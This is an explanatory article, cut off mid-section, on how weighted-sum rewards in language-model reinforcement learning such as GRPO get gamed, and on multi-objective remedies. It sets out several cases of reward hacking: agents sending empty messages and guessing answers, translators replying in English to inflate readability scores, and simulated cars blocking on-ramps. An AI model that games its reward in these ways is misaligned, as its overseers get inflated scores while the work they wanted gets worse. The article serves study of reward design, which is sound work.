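# Weighted-Sum Reward Functions: How They Are Gamed and What Multi-Objective Methods Offer

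## What a weighted-sum reward is

A weighted-sum reward combines several measurements of a learning system's behaviour into a single training score. The designers choose metrics, such as how often the system's answers are right, how much computing it uses and how often it breaks a rule. They multiply each score by a fixed weight, add the results and train the system to maximise the total. This method, also called linear scalarisation, is a common way to handle several goals at once in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Developers of large language models use it when they want answers that are correct and also short, tidy or take little computing to produce.

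A weighted-sum reward can go up while the behaviour gets worse, because gains on an easy metric can offset losses on the one that matters. Some remedies change the weights during training, while others keep the metrics separate instead of adding them up.

### Policies, returns and the need for one number

A policy is the rule, learned in training, by which a system chooses what to do in each situation. A language model's policy assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words), given the text so far. A trajectory is a complete run of a task from start to end. The reward is the number that the training program assigns to what the system did, and the return is the total reward along a trajectory, often with later rewards counted less. Because the policy chooses partly at random, its return varies from run to run, so the goal of training is to maximize the expected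 return, which is the average over runs.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write this aim as

J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for its return and E for the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. They show that a long line of training methods, from the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 to those now in use for language models, maximises this same quantity.

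Designers with several goals start from something richer than R(τ). They have a vector reward, which is the list of metric scores r1, r2, ..., rk before any combination. The weighted sum turns the list into one number:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wk·rk.

A metric that counts something bad, such as rule violations, gets a negative weight. Because R is a weighted sum, its expected value is the same weighted sum of the metrics' expected values. If you know a policy's average score on each metric, you can therefore calculate its average total without looking at individual runs.

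The list has to become a single number because of how the update rule works. In the basic form that Shen and colleagues derive, the training program samples a trajectory, works out which small change to θ would make its actions more likely, and multiplies that change by R(τ). A large positive return pushes strongly towards those actions, and a negative return pushes away from them. A list such as (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) doesn't determine the size of the push, and if some scores are good and others bad, it doesn't determine the direction either. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, write that fixed weights are practical because they are simple and work with standard training algorithms without modification. However, adding the scores together loses information. As Yuan and colleagues point out, with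 equal weights, responses that score (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) get the same reward, though the first might be a correct answer in a messy format and the second a neat answer that is wrong.

Some policies can be compared without weights. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. Dominance is hard to dispute, but it leaves many pairs unranked. If one policy has accuracy 0.80 and efficiency 0.30, and another has 0.55 and 0.58, neither dominates. A weighted sum ranks every pair or declares a tie, and when neither policy dominates, the ranking depends on the weights.

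### How GRPO uses the number

Many recent language models learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the current policy writes a group of responses, sixteen in DeepSeek's case, and each response i receives one reward r_i. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from r_i and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread:

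A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation).

The result, A_i, is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The size of the advantage determines how much, within limits that keep any single update from moving the policy too far. Older methods train a second network to predict the normal return in a given situation. GRPO instead compares each response with the rest of its group, which saves memory. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no learning signal, a problem that *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) examines in connection with length penalties.

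### Rewards in published systems

DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a very simple weighted sum, an accuracy reward plus a format reward with equal weight. Fixed rules computed both. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran submitted code against test cases. For format, a second check looked for the model's reasoning between designated tags. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also tended to mix English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, so for its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a third term, the proportion of words in the target language. This term slightly lowered the model's performance in their tests, but they kept it because people found the output easier to read.

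In this reward, accuracy is the primary term, which represents the task itself. The designers added format and language consistency as auxiliary terms because they also care about other properties of the output.

Length is another frequent auxiliary term, since long chains of reasoning cost money. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compare the responses that the model samples for the same problem. A correct response receives

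0.5 − (its length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length),

so the shortest response in the sample gets +0.5 if it is correct and the longest gets −0.5. An incorrect response can receive the negative values but never a positive one, so a wrong answer earns nothing by being brief. The length term then joins the correctness reward through a weighting parameter, for which Du and colleagues give no value alongside the formula. (They trained with a different algorithm from GRPO, but the reward has the same additive shape.)

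In *Train Long, Think Short*, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a weighted sum of correctness, length and format as the reward. The length term rises steadily to its maximum at a target length, then falls back to zero at twice the target. Unlike the Kimi term, it is the same whether or not the answer is right. In one setting, the researchers deliberately put more weight on length (0.6) than on correctness (0.3). If both terms run from 0 to 1 and we ignore format, a wrong answer of exactly the target length scores 0.6, while a correct answer more than twice as long as the target scores 0.3.

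Systems of several cooperating agents bring in a further kind of term, for collaboration. *PRIME* (2026) describes a system trained with GRPO in which one agent executes a task and another verifies the work. Its default reward is

R = 10·task + 1·verification + 0.5·efficiency + 0.1·format,

where the verification term measures whether the two agents' outputs are consistent. Agreement is not the same as being right, and two agents can be consistent in error, but at these weights a full score for agreement is worth only a tenth of a full score for the task.

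Some designers use many more terms. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) trains pairs of agents on six tasks. In one, the agents gather resources in the game Minecraft, and the reward at each turn is 8.0 times the progress made, plus 7.0 for completing the goal, plus 0.1 for each useful message about resources, minus 0.1 for each wasted attempt at extraction, plus two small bonuses for moving into the right zone. The agents would need to send seventy useful messages to match the reward for completing the goal, which is implausible in an episode of at most four turns. The reward for a simulated phone assistant has eleven terms and the one for a file-management task has twelve. Several terms appear in both with different weights. Useful communication, for example, has a weight of 0.08 in the first and 0.18 in the second. These small terms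 give the agents feedback before a task is complete, but the researchers judge the trained system by task success or answer match instead of by the reward.

Designs differ in what they count as good collaboration, and sometimes one penalizes what another rewards. The coordination term in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) penalizes redundant turns, over-long messages and disputes that reopen settled decisions, whereas the Minecraft reward favors sending messages, provided they are useful. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 by rewarding the coordinating agent for the task result, for real speed gains from parallel work and for ensuring that every sub-agent finished, and reduced the weights on the last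 two to zero during training.

A measure of collaboration can also assess what messages achieve. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that must find tools scattered across a network when each agent can see only its neighbours. It scores task success, collaboration and efficiency separately. The collaboration score depends on whether the agents queried the remote tools that the task required, got results back and used those results correctly, so a system could not score well on it merely by sending messages.

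### Four policies and one sum

Liu (2025), in *Free Agent in Agent-Based Mixture-of-Experts Generative AI Framework*, proposes a reward with four terms for teams of AI agents:

R = α·accuracy + β·synergy + γ·efficiency − δ·penalty.

Synergy here means how well an agent works with the others, as shown by the quality of its communication or the frequency of successful handoffs. Liu reports no experiments and gives no numerical weights, saying that designers will typically find the weights by trial and error. The four terms still fairly describe what people want from such a team, and they suit a small example.

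The example is invented, and so are all its numbers. A team of AI agents works through a set of tasks. Accuracy is the share of tasks it gets right. Collaboration is the share of steps in which one agent sends a message to another. Efficiency is the share of the computing budget left over at the end, and violations is the rate at which the team breaks its rules. The designers choose weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.2, which look sensible enough, with accuracy counting most. Training could lead the team to any of four policies:

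| Policy | Accuracy | Collaboration | Efficiency | Violations | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.590 |
| Quick | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.610 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.583 |
| Idle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.300 |

Under Quick, the agents send each other an empty message at every step and guess the answers fast. The metric counts the empty messages, and guessing leaves most of the budget unspent. Under Idle, the team does nothing, which counts as very efficient.

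Quick has the highest sum, 0.02 points above Careful. It loses 0.25 points to Careful on accuracy (half of the 0.50 difference in the scores) and 0.01 on violations, but gains 0.10 on collaboration and 0.18 on efficiency. The designers, looking at the table, would pick Careful or perhaps Balanced, because Quick gets 70% of its tasks wrong.

No policy in the table dominates another, so the designers cannot use dominance to choose among them. Careful beats Quick on accuracy and violations but loses on the other two metrics, and every other pair involves a similar trade-off. Even Idle is Pareto-optimal among the four, because no other policy saves as much of the budget. If there were a fifth policy with scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05, Balanced would dominate it, and the designers could discard it without using any weights.

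The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not they can write it down. The proxy reward is what training optimises instead, here the weighted sum. Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse, as in a move from Careful to Quick. The formal definition compares how the proxy reward and the true objective rank pairs of policies. The term does not imply intention on the system's part. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, which in this example includes sending empty messages.

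GRPO can magnify a lead as small as 0.02. Suppose a group contains one run in each of the four styles, and each run scores exactly the figures in its row. The mean reward is 0.521 and the standard deviation is 0.128, so the advantages are +0.54 for Careful, +0.70 for Quick, +0.49 for Balanced and −1.73 for Idle. Training mostly pushes the team away from doing nothing, and strengthens the other three styles by similar amounts. Once the team stops producing Idle runs, a group might contain only the other three styles. Their rewards are so close together that the standard deviation drops to 0.011, and dividing by it gives advantages of −0.38 for Careful, +1.37 for Quick and −0.99 for Balanced. Training now makes Careful less likely, even though its reward is still 0.590.

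## What the weights mean and why they are hard to choose

Only the ratios between weights matter. If the designers in the example doubled all four weights, every policy's sum would double and the ranking would stay the same. Under GRPO even the advantages would stay the same, because the standard deviation would double too. Each ratio is an exchange rate that sets how much of one metric makes up for losing a unit of another.

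### Weights as exchange rates

The designers put a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.3 on efficiency, so a gain of 0.10 in efficiency makes up for a loss of 0.06 in accuracy (0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6). A team that saves another tenth of its budget can therefore get six more tasks in every hundred wrong without losing reward. Violations trade against accuracy at a rate of 0.4, so four more right answers in every hundred offset a 0.10 rise in the violation rate. The designers may have thought about each weight separately without asking whether they would accept these trades.

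The rate of exchange between accuracy and speed is also the same at every level. A fall in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.89 lowers the reward as much as a fall from 0.30 to 0.24, and the same gain in speed offsets either. Someone who would give up a little accuracy for speed when the team is nearly always right might refuse when it is usually wrong, but fixed weights can't represent that preference.

Small changes in the weights can reverse the choice of policy. If w is the weight on accuracy and the other three weights stay fixed, Careful scores 0.80w + 0.19 and Quick scores 0.30w + 0.46, so they tie at w = 0.54. Quick scores higher at 0.50 and Careful at 0.55, and the designers cannot tell from the task which weight is right. Cutting the collaboration weight from 0.20 to 0.15 would also put Careful ahead, as would cutting the efficiency weight from 0.30 to 0.26. The violations weight would have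 to more than triple to have the same effect.

Some published rewards contain exchange rates that hardly anyone would defend. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. For nine of the rewards, they could estimate the return of a car that stays parked and of one that drives halfway to its destination and then crashes. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

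They also calculated how much risk each reward makes worthwhile. A toy example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, shows the arithmetic. A successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If p is the chance of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. The penalty looks heavy next to the reward for success, yet this reward favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted the same kind of break-even point into kilometres per collision. By their rough estimates, none of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The most cautious would still have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video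 game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

A practical reason to set a low collision penalty is that a learner that still drives badly may respond to a high one by never moving. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a low penalty and raise it during training.

The metrics also come in different units. Even the consequences of breaking traffic laws include fines, hours lost in court and perhaps time in prison, and Knox and colleagues know of no obvious conversion between them. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Some prices already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, the figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes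 late, still need a price, but people can debate a price more easily than a weight of 0.3.

### Nominal and effective weights

Even if the designers choose the right exchange rates, training may not reflect them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a metric affects the advantages only through differences between responses. If every response scores the same on a metric, that metric has no effect, whatever its weight. A metric's effective weight, meaning its actual influence on the sum, can therefore differ from its nominal weight, the number in the formula. For independent metrics, the effective weight is proportional to the nominal weight times the metric's standard deviation. If two such metrics have equal nominal weights and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05, the first has ten times the influence of the second.

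The running example contains a larger imbalance. Collaboration and violations have weights of the same magnitude, 0.2, but the standard deviation across the four policies is 0.364 for collaboration and 0.021 for violations. Collaboration therefore moves the weighted sum about seventeen times as much. The designers may have meant the two to count equally, but violations barely affect the reward.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the general relation. For a large group, the correlation between metric i and the GRPO advantage is

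(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ·σ_i),

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the metric (after any weighting), σ is that of the total reward, and X_i is the sum of the metric's covariances with all the others. If the metrics are independent, X_i is zero and the formula reduces to σ_i/σ, so the metrics that vary most have the most influence.

The covariance term matters when metrics overlap. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write code with a seven-term reward that includes 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. A program can't run unless it has valid syntax and compiles, so any program that earns the 0.25 for running also earns the 0.10 for syntax and compilation, and reading the weights one at a time understates its reward.

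Ichihara and colleagues first tested the effect in an artificial problem where a learner repeatedly chooses among 50 options. Each option has a hidden value, which three rewards measure with random noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second so that the two would conflict. Under GRPO, the noisiest reward had the largest effective weight although it carried the least information, and the other two improved slowly or not at all.

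They then trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was jReadability, a formula for how easy Japanese text is to read. The two had equal nominal weights, but readability varied more. On news texts translated by Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the standard deviations were 0.064 for BLEURT and 0.205 for readability. As a check, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. The results for Llama were:

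| Training method | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

In one example, the GRPO-trained model answered in simple English, and the formula gave the answer a Japanese readability score of 0.99. In a parallel experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training.

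MO-GRPO, in the last row of the table, remedies this by standardising each metric separately within the group before adding them, so that every metric has the same spread. If the metrics are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the advantage. In the Chinese experiment, this cut the share of outputs in the wrong language to 5.6%.

Part of that gain came from compensating for a bad metric. When Ichihara and colleagues changed the readability score to penalise text that was not in Chinese, the share of such text in GRPO's outputs fell to 1.2%. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. The damage also varied between models. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO improved readability and left BLEURT unchanged.

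Giving rewards equal influence can also leave a model with little improvement. In an instruction-following task, Ichihara and colleagues combined a quality score that tends to favour long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed the Llama model's score on either. They regard this as the right result when two equally important rewards conflict, but someone who cared mainly about quality would have preferred GRPO, which raised the quality score from 5.26 to 5.56.

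### How standardisation can erase a weight

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel a weight completely. Suppose a reward consists of correctness plus a small weight times brevity, and on a hard problem all eight sampled answers are wrong. Two of them are short and earn the brevity reward, while the other six earn nothing. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the mean reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so each short answer has an advantage of

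(0.1 − 0.025) / 0.0433 = 1.73.

With a weight of 0.01, the mean and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, and the advantage is still 1.73. The designers have cut the weight by 90%, but on this problem training pushes just as hard towards short wrong answers. (Many programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 would lower the second figure only to 1.69.)

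The weight matters again if one of the answers is correct. If one of the six long answers is right and earns 1, the short wrong answers have an advantage of −0.15 with a brevity weight of 0.1 and −0.36 with a weight of 0.01. Training discourages them at both weights, and more strongly at the lower one, as the designers intended. The weight therefore has the least effect on problems that the model can't yet solve.

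*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related loss of information. If two responses are each scored 0 or 1 on two metrics, their totals might be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. Standardising each pair gives the same advantages in all three cases, −0.71 and +0.71 (using the standard deviation that divides by n − 1). So when the other response fails both metrics, a response that succeeds on both gets the same credit as one that succeeds on only one.

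Without division by the standard deviation, the brevity advantages in the example would be 0.075 and 0.0075, in proportion to the weights. But the metric with the larger spread would still dominate the sum, which is why readability still dominated translation in the table above after this change. Liu and colleagues tried the same change when training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. The model never learned the format, and 0% of its answers were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3% under ordinary GRPO.

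Their own method, GDPO, also standardises each metric separately. It then multiplies each result by its weight, adds them and rescales the totals across the whole training batch. Because the weights are applied after each metric is standardised, they still affect the result. For the eight wrong answers, correctness drops out because it doesn't vary, and the brevity advantage before the final rescaling is 1.73 times the weight, which is 0.173 for a weight of 0.1 and 0.0173 for a weight of 0.01. MO-GRPO has no step for weights. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any metric by a positive number leaves MO-GRPO's ranking of responses unchanged, which is useful when the scales are arbitrary. But weights are also positive numbers, so designers who weight the raw rewards before applying MO-GRPO set no priorities. They would have to apply the weights after standardising, an extension that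 Ichihara and colleagues propose but leave to future work.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on several tasks. In tool calling, GDPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%, averaged over five runs, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens, and tested the models on problems from the AIME competition:

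| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: GDPO | Over limit: GRPO | Over limit: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both metrics, but every model was less accurate on these problems than before training. The models did learn to give shorter answers. Before training, between 71% and 92% of their answers had exceeded the length limit.

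Changing the weights also did not reliably control answer length. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight for the seven-billion-parameter model. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and not always in the expected direction. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that a model learns to write short answers much more easily than correct ones.

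Standardising each metric also has a drawback, because the exchange rates then depend on how the scores happen to vary within each group. In the running example, suppose a group contains one run in each of the four styles, and the designers' original weights are applied to metrics standardised across that group. Before any rescaling across the batch, the advantages are +0.38 for Careful, +0.09 for Balanced, 0.00 for Quick and −0.48 for Idle. Careful now leads, as the designers wanted, but it does so because of a very small difference in violations. The violation rates range only from 0 to 0.05, and standardisation gives them the same spread as the accuracy scores, which range from 0 to 0.80. If Careful and Quick swapped violation rates, Quick would lead with +0.47 and Careful would fall to −0.09.

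This matters most when the model has nearly mastered a metric, so the remaining differences are mostly noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses in which fluctuations of 0.05 in a mastered metric become advantages of ±1.41. The metric the model is still learning contributes 1.73, and adding the advantages from both metrics reverses the order of two responses. The paper's remedy is to change the weights during training.

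Later comparisons support GDPO less strongly than the original experiments did. In He and colleagues' tool-calling tests, GDPO beat GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lost with a three-billion-parameter one (35.6% against 36.3%). Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on code generation with models of four sizes. Average scores differed by less than 0.2 percentage points at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

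Hu and colleagues propose CorrGRPO, which keeps the weighted sum and changes only the denominator. It replaces the standard deviation with a quantity calculated from the correlations between metrics, which do not depend on scale. When only one metric varies, as with the eight wrong answers, that quantity is 1, so the advantages are 0.075 and 0.0075 and still reflect the weight. The weighted sum still determines the order of responses within a group, so a metric with a large spread can still decide which response comes first. At the largest model size, CorrGRPO averaged 51.5% on the coding tests, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO.

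### How people choose weights

Most designers find weights by trial and error. Eight of the driving teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the weights or metrics until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners surveyed had designed their most recent reward this way.

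These are earlier studies, and neither concerns language models. But Booth and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how specialists go wrong even on a very small problem. Thirty people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to design a reward for an agent in a grid world. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. The participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, which are in effect weights on four yes-or-no metrics.

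Of the thirty participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task for at least some positions of the food and water. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which collects 0.3 at every step, even though the numbers seem to rank the four states reasonably. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was, and far fewer considered how the rewards would add up over time.

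Weights that work in one training setup may also fail in another. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards for the same grid world and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. They then lowered the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most comparisons between different learning algorithms also gave correlations near zero. This evidence comes from one small domain, but *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in language models, where an auxiliary weight that was safe at one model size failed at another.

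Researchers have tried to help people choose weights. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a study in which 14 robotics experts designed driving rewards over four rounds. Since there was no true reward to compare their designs with, the researchers counted seven kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as collisions and leaving the track. Muslimani and colleagues instead start from an expert's judgements about pairs of runs. Their score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is 1 if the reward ranks every pair as the expert does and −1 if it reverses every pair. In a study with 11 practitioners who chose between ready-made rewards for the same food-and-water task, access to the score raised the rate of successful choices by 41%.

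Choosing weights from scratch is harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of the reward in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them watched 15 pairs of video clips, knew which clip in each pair the expert preferred and could see the return that their current weights gave to each clip. Six participants also saw the alignment score. Policies trained with their final weights landed on the pad in 63% of trials on average, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

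Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 times without it. A high score is also evidence only about the kinds of behaviour that appear in the clips. If none of the clips shows a policy like Quick, an expert's rankings can't reveal that the weights favour it.

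## When optimising the sum makes the intended result worse

Training can raise a weighted sum and lower the true objective whenever the two rank a pair of policies in opposite order, as they do with Careful and Quick in the running example. Such conflicts are almost unavoidable, but the resulting harm varies widely, depending on whether the designers left a metric out or only gave it the wrong weight, and on what trade-offs the task allows.

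### Hackable pairs

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take two reward functions, and let J1(π) and J2(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. The functions form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

If J1 is the proxy and J2 the true objective, a learner that moves from policy π to policy π′ raises J1 and lowers J2. The pair is unhackable if J1 and J2 never rank two policies in opposite orders, though one may rate two policies as equal when the other does not.

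Suppose the designers' true objective were a weighted sum with 0.56 on accuracy, but they trained with 0.50 by mistake. Quick scores higher than Careful at 0.50, but at 0.56 Careful scores 0.638 and Quick 0.628. The two weightings are therefore a hackable pair.

Wrong weights that look harmless can rank a worse result above a better one. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to its owner, who simplifies the reward to 1 per room. If the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, the simplified reward never ranks a worse result above a better one, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the simplified reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) above cleaning only the kitchen (1 point), although the owner values the kitchen at 3 and the other two rooms at 2.5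 together.

Even the harmless case stops being harmless once the robot can act at random. With the original values, a robot that always cleans the attic and also does the bedroom one time in ten gets an average simplified reward of 1.1, while one that always cleans only the kitchen gets 1. But the kitchen robot has the higher true value, 2 compared with an average of 1.15.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the return on one while lowering it on the other. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, this holds only if the two functions rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that gives every policy the same return is useless for training, so a useful proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

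Expected return is the sum, over every situation and action, of the reward for taking that action in that situation times the expected number of times the policy does so, with later times counting for less. This sum is linear in the expected counts, so a policy that picks at random between two others at the start of each run has an expected return equal to the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of picking each.

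Suppose the proxy rates policies A and B as equal, while A is truly better. If a third policy C has a higher proxy return, a mixture that follows B nearly always and C occasionally has a slightly higher proxy return than A, but its true return stays close to B's and so below A's. If C has a lower proxy return, mixing a little of it into A gives a policy with a lower proxy return than B but a higher true return. In the cleaning example, A is the kitchen alone, B the attic alone and C the attic with the bedroom. An unhackable proxy can differ from the true objective only through ties, and mixing can turn any such tie into a reversal.

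This argument uses policies that pick a plan at the start and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds for policies that choose each action from the current situation alone. It still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. It fails for a finite list of policies, where useful unhackable proxies always exist as long as the policies behave differently.

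Two weighted sums of the same metrics therefore form a hackable pair whenever they rank any policies differently. A very small change in the weights is enough. Accuracy weights of 0.50 and 0.51 put the four policies in the table in the same order, but a team that follows Quick in 94% of runs and Idle in the other 6% scores above Careful at 0.50 (0.591 against 0.590) and below it at 0.51 (0.594 against 0.598). To avoid this, the designers would have to get every ratio between the weights exactly right, unless the metrics are so closely linked that the ratio makes no difference.

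The gap in that example is only 0.004, so we can infer little about the size of the harm from the label "hackable". Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because it counts policies that training will never reach and treats a low proxy score for excellent behaviour as seriously as a high score for terrible behaviour. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small differences or take account of which policies training is likely to find.

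### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make a related objection to counting a proxy as safe only when it matches the true reward up to scaling. Almost no realistic proxy passes that test, and it can't separate reasonable proxies from foolish ones. They instead define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

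One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is negative total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars drive much like people, higher speeds are associated with shorter commutes. But training on speed alone leads them to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moves freely and the average speed rises, while the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

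Under this definition, whether training counts as reward hacking depends on the starting point. If the team in the running example already behaves like Careful and training turns it into Quick, that is reward hacking, provided the sum was a correlated proxy to begin with. If the team starts out as Idle, the same final policy is an improvement, because it gets 30% of its tasks right instead of none. The definition suits designers who have a decent system and want to know whether further training will damage it. It is less useful for judging how far the result falls short of what they could have achieved.

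### A missing metric

Designers often leave something out of a reward function because they cannot measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world that has several attributes people value. People's utility rises with each attribute, but raising an attribute uses limited resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step to increase the proxy.

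Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the process could not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, the squares of the four values can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

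Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being. With invented starting values, training might take it through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
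| True optimum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Proxy optimum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

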